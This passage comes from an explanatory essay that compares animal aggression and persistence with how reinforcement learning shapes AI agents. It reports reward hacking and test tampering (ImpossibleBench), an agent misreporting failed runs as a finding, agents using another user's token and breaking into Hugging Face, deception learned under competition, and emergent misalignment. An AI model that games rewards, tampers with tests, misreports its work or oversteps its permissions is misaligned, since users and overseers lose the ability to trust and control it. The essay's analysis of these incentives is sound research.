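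The count also predicts how often more training will rescue a failing run. At 1 in 232, where every run had failed, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times as much training, almost exactly the number predicted. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the successes from one in ten to ten in ten. Restarting from the original model was counterproductive because it discarded any progress the run had made. The researchers also changed the training recipe in twelve ways, including the learning rate and model size. Some changes doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed, but the count remained the best predictor.

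One training run can therefore be a poor guide to what an environment rewards. Near the threshold, two runs with the same settings may produce one agent that adapts after failure and another that keeps repeating the failed action.

The experiment has limits. The largest model had 85 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The games used only 108 words, and the figure of 35 applies only to this world and this recipe. The researchers also looked at single decisions by OLMo-3-7B, a public model about 80 times larger. After one failure, it switched 95 percent of the time when its attachment to the usual tool was weak and 74 percent when that attachment was strong. But it won only 60 percent of ordinary games, mostly because it wrote invalid actions, so they could not train it in the same way. Their world also leaves out the thrush's option of stopping, since an agent that stops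 earns nothing.

### Exploration by language models

The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes ordinary language models explore more is mixed. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Thomas Schmied and colleagues gave small Gemma models bandit problems, in which the player must learn which option has the highest average payoff. The models tended to settle too early on whatever had worked so far, but reinforcement learning made them explore more.

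Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found the opposite problem in small text-based grid worlds. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one, a boat earns reward for crossing arrows on a racetrack, but the designer wants it to complete laps. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini sometimes found that it could step onto one arrow, step back and collect the reward again. It kept doing this even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track instead.

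Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. The reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let the models find a rewarded strategy at once and settle on it before trying a safer one. The problem persisted with prompts that encouraged exploration and with entropy regularization, a standard technique that rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied.

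These results may not conflict. In a bandit problem, a model can try any option with a single choice and soon learn its reward. In a grid world, the better strategy can take many correct steps, and a model that already has a rewarded routine may almost never complete them. That would fit the key-and-chest result, though nobody has counted successful groups in these grid worlds. But where the safer route earns less visible reward, training would not select for it no matter how much the model explored.

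The strongest current models explore much better than these. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that a player has to work out without instructions. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and describes it as better at exploring unfamiliar environments.

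Learning from repeated failure has improved quickly as well. The research group Epoch AI tests this by having a model play a complex board game repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have since become the first models to improve substantially over ten games. These are tests of finished models, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

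### Settling for the first attempt

A model that explores well in a puzzle may not do so in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have raised the limit and repeated the runs.

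Training may encourage agents to stop at the first acceptable result. When the reward depends only on passing the tests, improving an answer that already passes does not increase it. This habit does more damage in research, where no test can show that the work is good enough. But a simpler explanation for Astra's mistake is that it did not recognize the failed runs as its own error. An agent can't decide to try again if it doesn't notice that it has failed. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which gives this second explanation some support.

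More experimenting does not always solve the problem either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently invented. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best agent achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains.

### When stopping earns nothing

The thrush can abandon a snail because it can look for other food. An agent in training usually gains nothing comparable by stopping early, because the steps it saves don't carry over to the next task. If stopping scores zero and another try has any chance of success, trying again is at least as good as stopping.

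Giving up can raise the agent's score only if some tasks are impossible and the agent is rewarded for saying so. Suppose 10 percent of tasks are impossible, and an attempt at any other task succeeds 30 percent of the time. The agent has one attempt left. A correct report that the task is impossible scores 1, the same as solving a task, and a mistaken report scores 0.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is impossible | Value of one more try | Value of stopping |
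|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 14 percent | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 18 percent | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 24 percent | 0.23 | **0.24** |
| 4 | 32 percent | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The agent should stop after three failures. If every task were solvable, another try would be worth 0.30 no matter how many earlier tries had failed, and stopping would be worth nothing. Training only on solvable tasks would make agents stop less often, just as training without penalties for wrong answers makes them say "I don't know" less often.

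Developers have a practical reason to prefer solvable tasks. If every attempt at a task fails, the attempts provide no training signal and the computing time is wasted. DAPO, a training method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, therefore drops groups of attempts that all fail or all succeed. This makes sense for teaching a skill, but it also removes the tasks on which an agent could learn when to give up.

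Adding impossible tasks without rewarding honest reports could be worse than leaving them out. If seven attempts at an impossible task fail and the eighth rewrites the tests to pass, training makes such tampering more likely. The key-and-chest result suggests that a model that almost never tampers with tests might not learn to in a short run but might in a longer one, which would contain more groups in which tampering succeeded. This is an inference, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not study cheating.

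In ImpossibleBench (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini tested how trained models handle tasks they cannot complete legitimately. They altered the tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so a model that passes has either ignored them or exploited the tests. In one version, GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the time. When models could stop and flag the problem for a person, OpenAI's models cheated far less. At least some of the cheating therefore came from the lack of an acceptable way to stop rather than a fixed preference for cheating.

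### Going around an obstacle

An agent that tries to overcome every obstacle may also overcome those that somebody put there on purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February 2026, describes cases in which the model went too far to finish a task. In one, it lacked the credentials it needed and used another user's access token that it had found, when it should have stopped and asked.

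A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI later designed an evaluation modeled on the incident. The company describes GPT-6 Astra as much better than earlier models at understanding what users intend and at restraining its behavior.

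Neither case shows that training on solvable tasks was the cause. An agent might use another person's token because it has learned never to give up, because it misjudged what the user would allow, or because it gives little weight to permission in general. These explanations predict different behavior. If an agent has only learned persistence, offering full credit for reporting the missing credentials should make it use the token less often. An agent that disregards permission should still use it about as often, at least when that is the quicker way to finish.

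A penalty for unauthorized actions helps only to the extent that the grader notices them. Suppose finishing the task earns one point, stopping earns zero, and an unauthorized workaround finishes the task 60 percent of the time. If the grader catches one workaround in five, whether or not it succeeds, and subtracts a fixed penalty, the workaround earns an average of 0.6 points minus a fifth of that penalty. Training would favor the workaround unless the penalty exceeded three points. If honest stopping earned half a point, a penalty of just over half a point would be enough.

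## Scarcity and rivals: when aggression pays

Other thrushes don't affect how thick a snail's shell is, but they do affect whether a thrush should fight for the snail. An attack succeeds easily against a rival that backs off but may end in injury against one that fights back. Biologists study such contests with the hawk-dove game, which grew out of a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price.

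### The hawk-dove game

Two animals want the same resource, which is worth V. Each plays either hawk, which means fighting until it wins or gets hurt, or dove, which means never fighting. A hawk takes everything from a dove. Two doves have an even chance of getting the resource. Two hawks fight, and the loser pays a cost C for its injuries. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* describes these rules, which give the following average payoffs:

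| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Playing hawk earns | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Playing dove earns | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose a share p of the animals play hawk. The average payoff for hawks minus the average payoff for doves is then (V − pC)/2. Hawks do better than doves when p is below V/C and worse when it is above, so the population settles at

p = V/C

as long as C is greater than V. If V is greater, fighting pays against any rival and every animal plays hawk.

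Let V be 6 and C be 10. When half the animals are hawks, a hawk earns 2 on average and a dove 1.5, so hawks become more common. When 70 percent are hawks, a hawk earns 0.4 and a dove 0.9, so hawks become rarer. Hawks and doves do equally well when 60 percent of the animals are hawks.

| V | C | Stable share of hawks | Average payoff per contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60 percent | 1.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 percent | 0.8 |
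| 6 | 14 | 43 percent | 1.7 |
| 12 | 10 | 100 percent | 1.0 |

Scarcity mainly raises V, since a meal is worth more to an animal that can't easily find another. Raising V from 6 to 8 makes hawks more common, so more contests turn into fights and the average payoff falls even though each meal is worth more. When fights become more dangerous and C rises from 10 to 14, fewer animals fight and the average payoff goes up.

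In *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, simulated populations evolved to the predicted shares of hawks and doves, except when V/C was above 0.9. In those cases, doves disappeared by chance, and the remaining hawks died out because they lost more than they gained in the average contest.

### Fixed types and mixed behavior

A hawk share of 60 percent can arise because six animals in ten always fight, or because every animal fights in six contests out of ten. *Little Peacemakers*, a study of how microbes might influence their hosts' aggression, models both cases. The average aggression is the same, but repeatability is 1 in the population of fixed types and 0 in the population of mixers, so only the fixed types have personalities. The basic game does not predict which kind of population will evolve.

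The distinction matters for trained agents. If a single policy trains against copies of itself, and its probability p of playing hawk follows the replicator equation, then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2

This carries p to V/C, so the result is one agent that fights in 60 percent of contests, not a mixture of aggressive and peaceful agents. But if two separate policies train only against each other and one starts out slightly more aggressive, the other gains more by backing off, which makes aggression even more rewarding for the first. Eventually one always fights and the other never does. A developer who kept only one of the two would be misled about what the environment rewards.

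The game leaves out much about real animals. For example, its rivals are evenly matched, whereas in *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* the stronger player is more likely to win. *Genomic and neurobiological bases of variation in fighting strategies in gamecocks* states that the classic scenarios lack empirical support. The formula is best used to predict whether aggression should rise or fall, not its exact frequency.

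### Red squirrels in good and bad years

To test even the direction in the wild, researchers need a population in which competition varies widely and they can count surviving young. The red squirrels of Canada's Yukon meet both conditions. Each squirrel defends its own territory, and a young squirrel must find a vacant one and store spruce cones there to survive its first winter. The number of cones and the number of young squirrels looking for a territory both vary greatly from year to year.

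In *Selection on female behaviour fluctuates with offspring environment*, Taylor, Boutin and colleagues (2014) compared squirrel mothers' aggressiveness with the number of their young that survived the winter. To measure aggressiveness, they put a squirrel in a box, uncovered a mirror at one end and scored how it reacted to its reflection. They ran 359 trials on 105 females.

For each of eight years, they estimated a selection gradient, the change in relative fitness associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a trait when the other measured traits stay the same. A gradient of 0.78 means that a mother one standard deviation more aggressive than average had 78 percent more surviving young than average. The table lists the years from least to most competitive, measured by how many young the mothers in the study bore for each one that survived.

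| Year | Young born per survivor | Selection gradient for aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.0 | −0.41 |
| 2003 | 3.3 | −0.17 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | −0.62 |
| 2010 | 3.5 | −0.02 |
| 2007 | 3.6 | −0.07 |
| 2009 | 5.2 | +0.56 |
| 2006 | 7.5 | +0.66 |
| 2008 | 10.6 | +0.78 |

Aggressive mothers did better than other mothers in the three years of intense competition, and the same or worse in the other five. Using a similar measure of competition for the whole population, Taylor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between competition and the selection gradient for aggressiveness. Aggressive mothers did not bear more young, but in the competitive years more of their young survived the winter, perhaps because the young inherited their mothers' aggressiveness or because of how the mothers cared for them.

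The estimates for single years are uncertain because each squirrel's score comes from a few noisy trials. When Taylor and colleagues accounted for this, the average size of the gradients fell from 0.41 to 0.25, and the interval for every year included zero. The link with competition remained, with a correlation of 0.95. But it is based on eight years in one population, and nobody manipulated the competition, so something else that varied with the cone crop could be responsible.

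### Where the animal results conflict

In a later study of the same squirrels, *Sex- and context-specific associations between personality and a measure of fitness*, Haines, Nason and colleagues counted the young that 137 females and 135 males produced over their lives. Aggressive females bore more young, although Taylor and colleagues had found no link between aggressiveness and the number born. But neither females' nor males' aggressiveness predicted how many of their young survived their first winter. This may be because gains in competitive years and losses in easy ones cancel out over a lifetime, but that would not explain the extra births.

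Among males, aggressive squirrels fathered more young than others if they had lived through a bumper cone crop as adults, and fewer if they had not. Haines and colleagues had predicted an advantage in bumper years because some males then kill litters, after which the mothers breed again. Plentiful food can therefore favor aggression when it creates something new to fight over, which runs against the simple idea that scarcity favors aggression. Haines and colleagues also caution that a squirrel's reaction to a mirror may not be a pure measure of aggression.

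A young squirrel's own behavior may matter less than its mother's. The Wildlife Society's *For red squirrels there is no winning personality* reports a study led by the biologist Martinig in which neither activity nor aggression affected juveniles' survival. Food, weather and predators mattered more.

Hunger can also make animals fight less. *Divergent Evolution of Male Aggressive Behaviour* reports that fish from two populations of the same species were less aggressive after a week without food (p = 0.023). The hawk-dove game can explain this if weak animals risk more by fighting. *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* models a version of the game in which players have reserves, and dove is the better strategy for players with low reserves. Asset protection suggests the opposite, since an animal with poor prospects has less to lose. Which effect is stronger probably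 depends on whether the animal is too weak to fight well or is merely unlikely to live long.

The effects of rivals and predators can also interact. The review *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* notes that fighting makes damselfly larvae conspicuous to predators, which in effect raises C. But fighting might also win a larva a refuge, which would raise V. The same review reports that crowding favored the survival of slow explorers in great tits, although fast explorers tend to be more aggressive.

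Even in one population in one season, whether aggression helps males reproduce can depend on how researchers measure success. In *Personality traits differentially affect components of reproductive success*, Peignier, Araya-Ajoy and colleagues (2023) studied poison frogs on a river island in French Guiana. Males that were both aggressive and exploratory attracted many mates, as did males that were neither. The males with the most offspring surviving to adulthood were exploratory but shy and unaggressive. A breeder who selected for matings would therefore get different frogs from one who selected for surviving young.

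### Gathering

The founding experiment on scarcity and aggression in deep reinforcement learning came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called Gathering, in which two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Collected apples reappear after some time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so an agent benefits from it only by having the apples to itself while the other is gone.

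The researchers varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured aggressiveness by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarce, as the hawk-dove game predicts, and when tagging removed a rival for longer.

The effect of removal time can be reconciled with the hawk-dove game, because a longer removal in effect raises V along with C. It mostly benefits the agent that shoots first, which gets more time alone with the apples. In the game, a higher C makes aggression rarer, but C is a loss that the attacker also risks.

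Leibo and colleagues also played policies from the peaceful and aggressive settings against each other and recorded what each earned. When individual and group interests conflicted, aggression was usually the better choice against either kind of opponent. Two agents that keep tagging each other each get some time alone, while an agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets none. This corresponds to a hawk-dove game in which V exceeds C, so theory predicts that every agent will fight.

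Changes to the agents also affected how often they fired. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, because the benefit of tagging a rival comes only afterward. Larger networks also fired more, which the researchers explain by saying that aiming at a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking up apples. In a second game, in which two wolves received more reward for catching prey together, larger networks cooperated more because cooperation was the harder skill. More capable agents therefore learn whatever the environment rewards, including behavior too difficult for weaker agents, rather than becoming more aggressive in general.

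### Conflict over a shared orchard

A follow-up experiment let the agents create the scarcity themselves. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in a larger orchard where apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. A spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10 percent chance of producing a new one at each step. A spot with none nearby never produces one, so an area the agents strip bare stays bare until the next episode. A hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

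Learning went through three phases:

- **Naivety**, up to about episode 900. Apples were plentiful, tagging brought no benefit and the agents soon stopped doing it.
- **Tragedy**, up to about episode 1,500. The agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
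- **Maturity**, from then on. The agents discovered that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival left more for themselves. They then began to tag each other when apples were more and more plentiful.

The harvest recovered during the third phase and slightly exceeded its original level, because agents that were out of the game could not strip the trees. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used up the apples much faster. Conflict therefore helped the group somewhat, although no agent was rewarded for protecting the orchard.

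Tagging may have spread from scarce to plentiful conditions simply because agents earned more by tagging in both, rather than because a habit carried over to situations where it didn't belong. By episode 3,000, agents that tagged earned more than agents that did not, however many others were tagging. The group would have earned the most with five taggers and seven non-taggers, but each non-tagger could earn more by switching to tagging. Perolat and colleagues did not set the level of scarcity in this experiment, so it is weaker evidence than Gathering about what scarcity causes.

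These two studies are now mainly of historical interest. In both, the standard network had only two hidden layers of 32 units each. In Gathering, that is about 34,000 weights if every layer is fully connected, while a small language model today has billions. The agents started from random weights and had never encountered any rule, including one against harming others. A current model enters such a game already trained on a great deal of text about fairness, sabotage and negotiation, and further training has usually taught it to avoid harm. Both experiments show that rewarding agents only for apples can lead them to attack rivals, but not how much scarcity or training it would take to produce the same behavior in a current model.

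### Language models in the Energy Society

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) made language models compete for scarce energy. Five small open models, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, each start with a supply of energy. They use some of it for every word they generate, and larger models use more per word. A model gains 200, 500 or 800 units for correctly answering an easy, medium or hard question, and models that solve the same question split the reward. A model that runs out of energy stops taking part unless another donates some. Each run lasts up to 30 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting five times.

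In the scarce setting, Hansen and colleagues cut the number of questions per round from twelve to six. When each model's instructions were to maximize its own energy, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds with either number of questions. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 14.0 rounds to 9.2, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 5.2 to 7.2, and both models' results varied a lot between runs. Models chose the same question as a rival more often, 17.2 times per run instead of 12.8, which is unsurprising with half as many to choose from. When the instructions were to maximize the group's energy, two of the small models gained more energy per unit used with six questions than with twelve. Hansen and colleagues cautiously suggest that models used less energy choosing from a shorter list.

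None of this measures aggression. In a separate experiment with the usual twelve questions, a model could spend 10 units to make one question worthless to everybody. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times, and only when playing for itself. The study did not offer sabotage in the scarce setting, so it can't show whether scarcity makes sabotage more common.

Sabotage also brought little benefit. A model that used it gave up its chance to answer a question that round and gained no energy from the question it destroyed. In Gathering, by contrast, removing a rival left more apples for the shooter. The models' restraint may reflect training against harmful behavior, but a purely selfish player would also have had little reason to sabotage anyone.

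Before each round, the models recommended actions to the whole group. When playing for themselves, they more often recommended the same question to several rivals while choosing a different one for themselves, and they sometimes asked rivals for donations. Such advice could reduce rivals' earnings without using up the adviser's turn, though some of it may have been careless rather than strategic.

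### Aggression from training and aggression from a prompt

Hansen and colleagues did not train any of the models, so every difference in behavior between settings is a response to the situation. In the main experiment, a Gemma model never donated energy when told to maximize its own, but used 29 percent of its actions to donate when told to maximize the group's total. Biologists call this plasticity, and it provides little evidence about what a competitive training environment would do to the model.

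Training can produce such plasticity. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, let simulated foragers evolve for a million steps in a world where food could run out. They then tested 50 of them individually with fixed weights. Nine ate more greedily when food was scarce than when it was plentiful, and the rest showed no clear difference. The foragers had no way to attack each other, so the result is evidence about greed rather than aggression.

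A few researchers have trained language models in competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained them on the versions that won. In one case, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing. In another, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. Competition changed these models' weights, and deception increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But the models deceived their audience, and had no way to attack a rival directly.

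Competition does not have to make a model harmful, either. In *SPIRAL*, Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model against copies of itself in games such as tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, and its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests improved. They were testing its reasoning, so the result does not show whether the model also became more likely to harm a rival outside the games.

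A direct test would be to train two copies of a model to run programs on a shared computer, where any agent can shut down another's program to free up computing time. One copy would train with plenty of computing time and the other with too little, and researchers would then test both copies in both conditions. If each copy shut down rivals' programs in 2 percent of the plentiful episodes and 20 percent of the scarce ones, the conditions during testing would explain the aggression. If the copy trained under scarcity still did so in 15 percent of the plentiful episodes, training would have left it with an aggressive disposition. Leibo and colleagues came close to this design when they moved trained agents between levels of scarcity, but in those matches they measured what the agents earned, not how often they fired.

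## Why selecting one disposition can change others

If some of the genes that make a bird bold also make it aggressive, a breeder who keeps only the boldest birds will get chicks that are bolder and more aggressive, even if the breeder ignored aggressiveness when choosing. Biologists call the increase in aggressiveness a correlated response.

### The breeder's equation for several traits

The breeder's equation given earlier covers one trait. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published a version for any number of traits:

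Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation, and β lists selection gradients like those in the study of squirrel mothers. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. The covariance of two traits is positive when animals with genes for high values of one tend to have genes for high values of the other.

For boldness (b) and aggressiveness (a), the equation becomes

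Δb = G_bb β_b + G_ab β_a

Δa = G_ab β_b + G_aa β_a

Suppose boldness and aggressiveness each have a genetic variance of 1, and their genetic covariance is 0.6. If the selection gradient is 0.5 for boldness and zero for aggressiveness, boldness rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Aggressiveness also rises, by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even though selection does not directly favor it.

| Selection on boldness | Selection on aggressiveness | Change in boldness | Change in aggressiveness |
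|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.30** |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

In the second row, aggressiveness becomes more common even though it lowers fitness. A gradient of −0.3 holds it steady but also slows the rise in boldness by about a third. The last row shows that animals can become bolder and less aggressive despite the link between the traits, though more slowly. This would be impossible if the two traits were perfectly correlated.

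### Spiders that eat their suitors

Fishing spiders may be an example of the second row of the table. Females sometimes attack and eat males before mating, which is a poor strategy for a female that still needs a mate. In 1997 Göran Arnqvist and Stefan Henriksson suggested that this behavior is a by-product of selection for aggressive feeding in juveniles, an idea now known as the spillover hypothesis. A young female that readily attacks prey gets more food, grows larger and later lays more eggs. If the same genes affect how she treats males, selection for aggressive juveniles also produces adults that kill potential mates.

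J. Chadwick Johnson and Andrew Sih later reported that, in a North American fishing spider, females that were more voracious toward prey were also more likely to attack males before mating. Neither study used Jonathan Pruitt's data. A correlation between the two behaviors doesn't show that they share genes, and a female might also attack because she is hungry or the male is a poor mate. Selecting on one trait and measuring the other tests for shared genes more directly.

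### Breeding for one trait and measuring another

Researchers who bred great tits for fast or slow exploration also tested the birds' willingness to take risks. They let a bird take a mealworm from a feeding table and, when it came back for a second, released a steel plate that sprang up in front of it. They scored birds that returned sooner for the worm as greater risk-takers. After four generations of selection on exploration alone, the fast line returned sooner than the slow line (p = 0.02). The researchers also bred separate lines for quick and slow returns. After two generations, the quick-return line explored an unfamiliar room faster than the slow-return line (p = 0.04).

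With selection in both directions, researchers can estimate the genetic correlation:

r = √[(CR_A / R_A) × (CR_B / R_B)]

R_A is the change in trait A when the breeder selects on A, and CR_A is the change in A when the breeder selects on B. In the example with boldness and aggressiveness, both ratios are 0.3/0.5, so r is 0.6.

Van Oers obtained genetic correlations of 0.51 to 0.66 from individual birds' scores and 0.84 to 1.00 from nest averages. In earlier work, the birds' observed scores correlated at only 0.17 to 0.45, so a breeder who relied on observed behavior would have underestimated the side effects. The genetic estimates are rough, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.34, and some lines had only seven nests. The lines bred for risk-taking did not differ significantly in their response to strange objects, which van Oers attributes to the small sample.

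Exploration is also correlated with aggressiveness in wild great tits. Thys, Pinxten and colleagues (2017), in *The Female Perspective of Personality in a Wild Songbird*, put a stuffed female on top of nest boxes during egg-laying and watched how the resident females reacted. Among the 51 females with scores for both traits, faster explorers were more aggressive toward the stuffed bird. Biologists call dispositions that are correlated across individuals a behavioral syndrome. This one may have a genetic basis, but the study measured only behavior.

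### Sticklebacks and trout

Syndromes can differ between populations of the same species. In 2007 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues compared 12 populations of three-spined stickleback, a small fish. Aggressiveness, activity and exploration were correlated in ponds with predatory fish, but much less so in ponds without them.

A comparison of ponds can't show that the predators caused the difference. In an experiment published the same year, Alison Bell and Andrew Sih tested whether predators could cause it. They measured sticklebacks' boldness under threat from a predator and their aggressiveness toward other sticklebacks, then exposed the fish to trout, which ate half of them. Boldness and aggressiveness were unrelated before the exposure and correlated afterward. Smith and Blumstein (2012) call it one of the most notable of the few studies of how experience changes such correlations.

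Selection can produce such a link in a single generation without changing how any survivor behaves. Suppose a pond holds 100 fish, each either bold or shy and either aggressive or peaceful, with 25 fish of each combination, so the two traits are uncorrelated. If trout eat half the fish and leave 18 bold aggressive ones, 18 shy peaceful ones and 7 of each mixed type, the correlation among the survivors is 0.44. Bell and Sih concluded that this kind of selection had contributed, but that surviving fish had also changed their behavior.

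Two traits can also rise together without being linked. Biologists took nine-spined sticklebacks, a related species, from four populations and raised them without any contact with predators. They found little sign of syndromes, yet the fish from ponds without predators were both bolder and more aggressive than those from the sea. The most likely explanation is that living in ponds favored each trait separately. In the equation, the covariance would then be zero and both gradients positive. If a model becomes both bolder and more aggressive during training, its developer can't tell from that alone whether the traits are linked or the environment is rewarding both.

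### The farm foxes

The most famous claim about correlated responses comes from a fox farm in Siberia. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for one trait, how calmly they reacted to people. Within a few decades the line produced foxes that sought out human company and wagged their tails. Some also had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears, as many dogs do. Biologists had noticed similar features in other domestic animals and called them the domestication syndrome. In a hypothesis published in 2014, the syndrome results from changes in the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that help form pigment, cartilage and the adrenal glands. If tame animals have fewer or slower-moving neural crest cells, selecting for tameness would alter all of these tissues.

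Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and found evidence that some of the supposedly new traits existed there before Belyaev began his experiment. They also argued that researchers had not shown that selection for tameness produces most of the syndrome's features, in foxes or in other species.

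Figures published in 1999 by Lyudmila Trut, Belyaev's successor, suggest that the answer differs between traits. A white star on the head appeared in 12.4 percent of the tame foxes and 0.7 percent of unselected farm foxes. Floppy ears were about equally rare in the two groups, at 0.23 percent and 0.17 percent. Even the white star may not be a response to selection, since a rare gene can become common by chance when a breeder uses few parents. The change in tameness is almost certainly inherited, but there is serious doubt about whether a whole syndrome of other traits came with it.

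### When the links break

How long a genetic link between two traits lasts depends on its cause. In *pleiotropy*, a single gene affects both traits, and the link persists as long as that gene varies. In *linkage disequilibrium*, separate genes affect each trait, and selection keeps certain combinations together. When that selection stops, reproduction gradually breaks up the combinations. If the genes are on different chromosomes, random mating halves the association every generation, leaving about 3 percent after five generations.

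A link between traits therefore constrains evolution most when it comes from pleiotropy and few other genes affect one trait without the other. Some traits have little connection. In the anole experiment, selection acted independently on behavior and on body shape. Genetic covariances also differ between populations of one species, so a covariance measured in one population may give the wrong prediction for another. Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues, in *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms*, tested more than 1,000 sticklebacks of known parentage and found that the genetic correlation between how much a fish explored at first and how much it then adjusted varied between populations.

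### The same equation for a network

A neural network has no genes, but its dispositions share weights, and rewarding one can move another for a similar reason. Let b and a be how boldly and how aggressively a model acts. Each depends on the model's weights, and for each there is a direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest, written ∇b and ∇a. If the average reward rises with boldness at rate β_b and with aggressiveness at rate β_a, a small training step of size η moves the weights by η(β_b ∇b + β_a ∇a). Aggressiveness then changes by

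Δa = η [ (∇a · ∇b) β_b + (∇a · ∇a) β_a ]

This has the same form as Lande's equation, with the overlap ∇a · ∇b in place of the genetic covariance. The overlap is positive when the same weight changes raise both dispositions, and in that case rewarding boldness alone also makes the model more aggressive.

The match is exact only for small steps of ordinary gradient ascent, and only if the two dispositions account for all of the reward. The overlaps also change during training. Even when the match is exact, G differs from the overlaps because it describes variation among individuals. A flock of identical birds would therefore not respond to selection, whereas a single network can have large overlaps by itself.

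The equation does not show which dispositions overlap. For that, researchers have to train a model on one behavior and test it for others.

### A narrow habit that spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to imitate 6,000 answers to coding requests. The code contained security flaws that the answers did not mention. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model then praised the idea of AI enslaving humans and gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers and users would want, compared with almost none of the original model's answers.

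In a comparison run, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment in the original run therefore came from something about writing insecure code without being asked and without warning the user, rather than from the code itself.

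The best current explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and later training changes which one it plays. Suppose a model starts with 99 to 1 odds that the assistant it is playing is helpful rather than malicious. A malicious assistant would put a flaw in its code half the time, and a helpful one 1 percent of the time. Training on one flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, raising its probability from 1 percent to 34 percent. A second raises it to 96 percent. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would write it, so the odds wouldn't change. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how the same code can have different effects depending on what the user asked for.

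In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in a model's internal activity. They identified a pattern that was active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Further training on a few hundred good answers also largely reversed the misalignment.

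### From cheating on tests to sabotage

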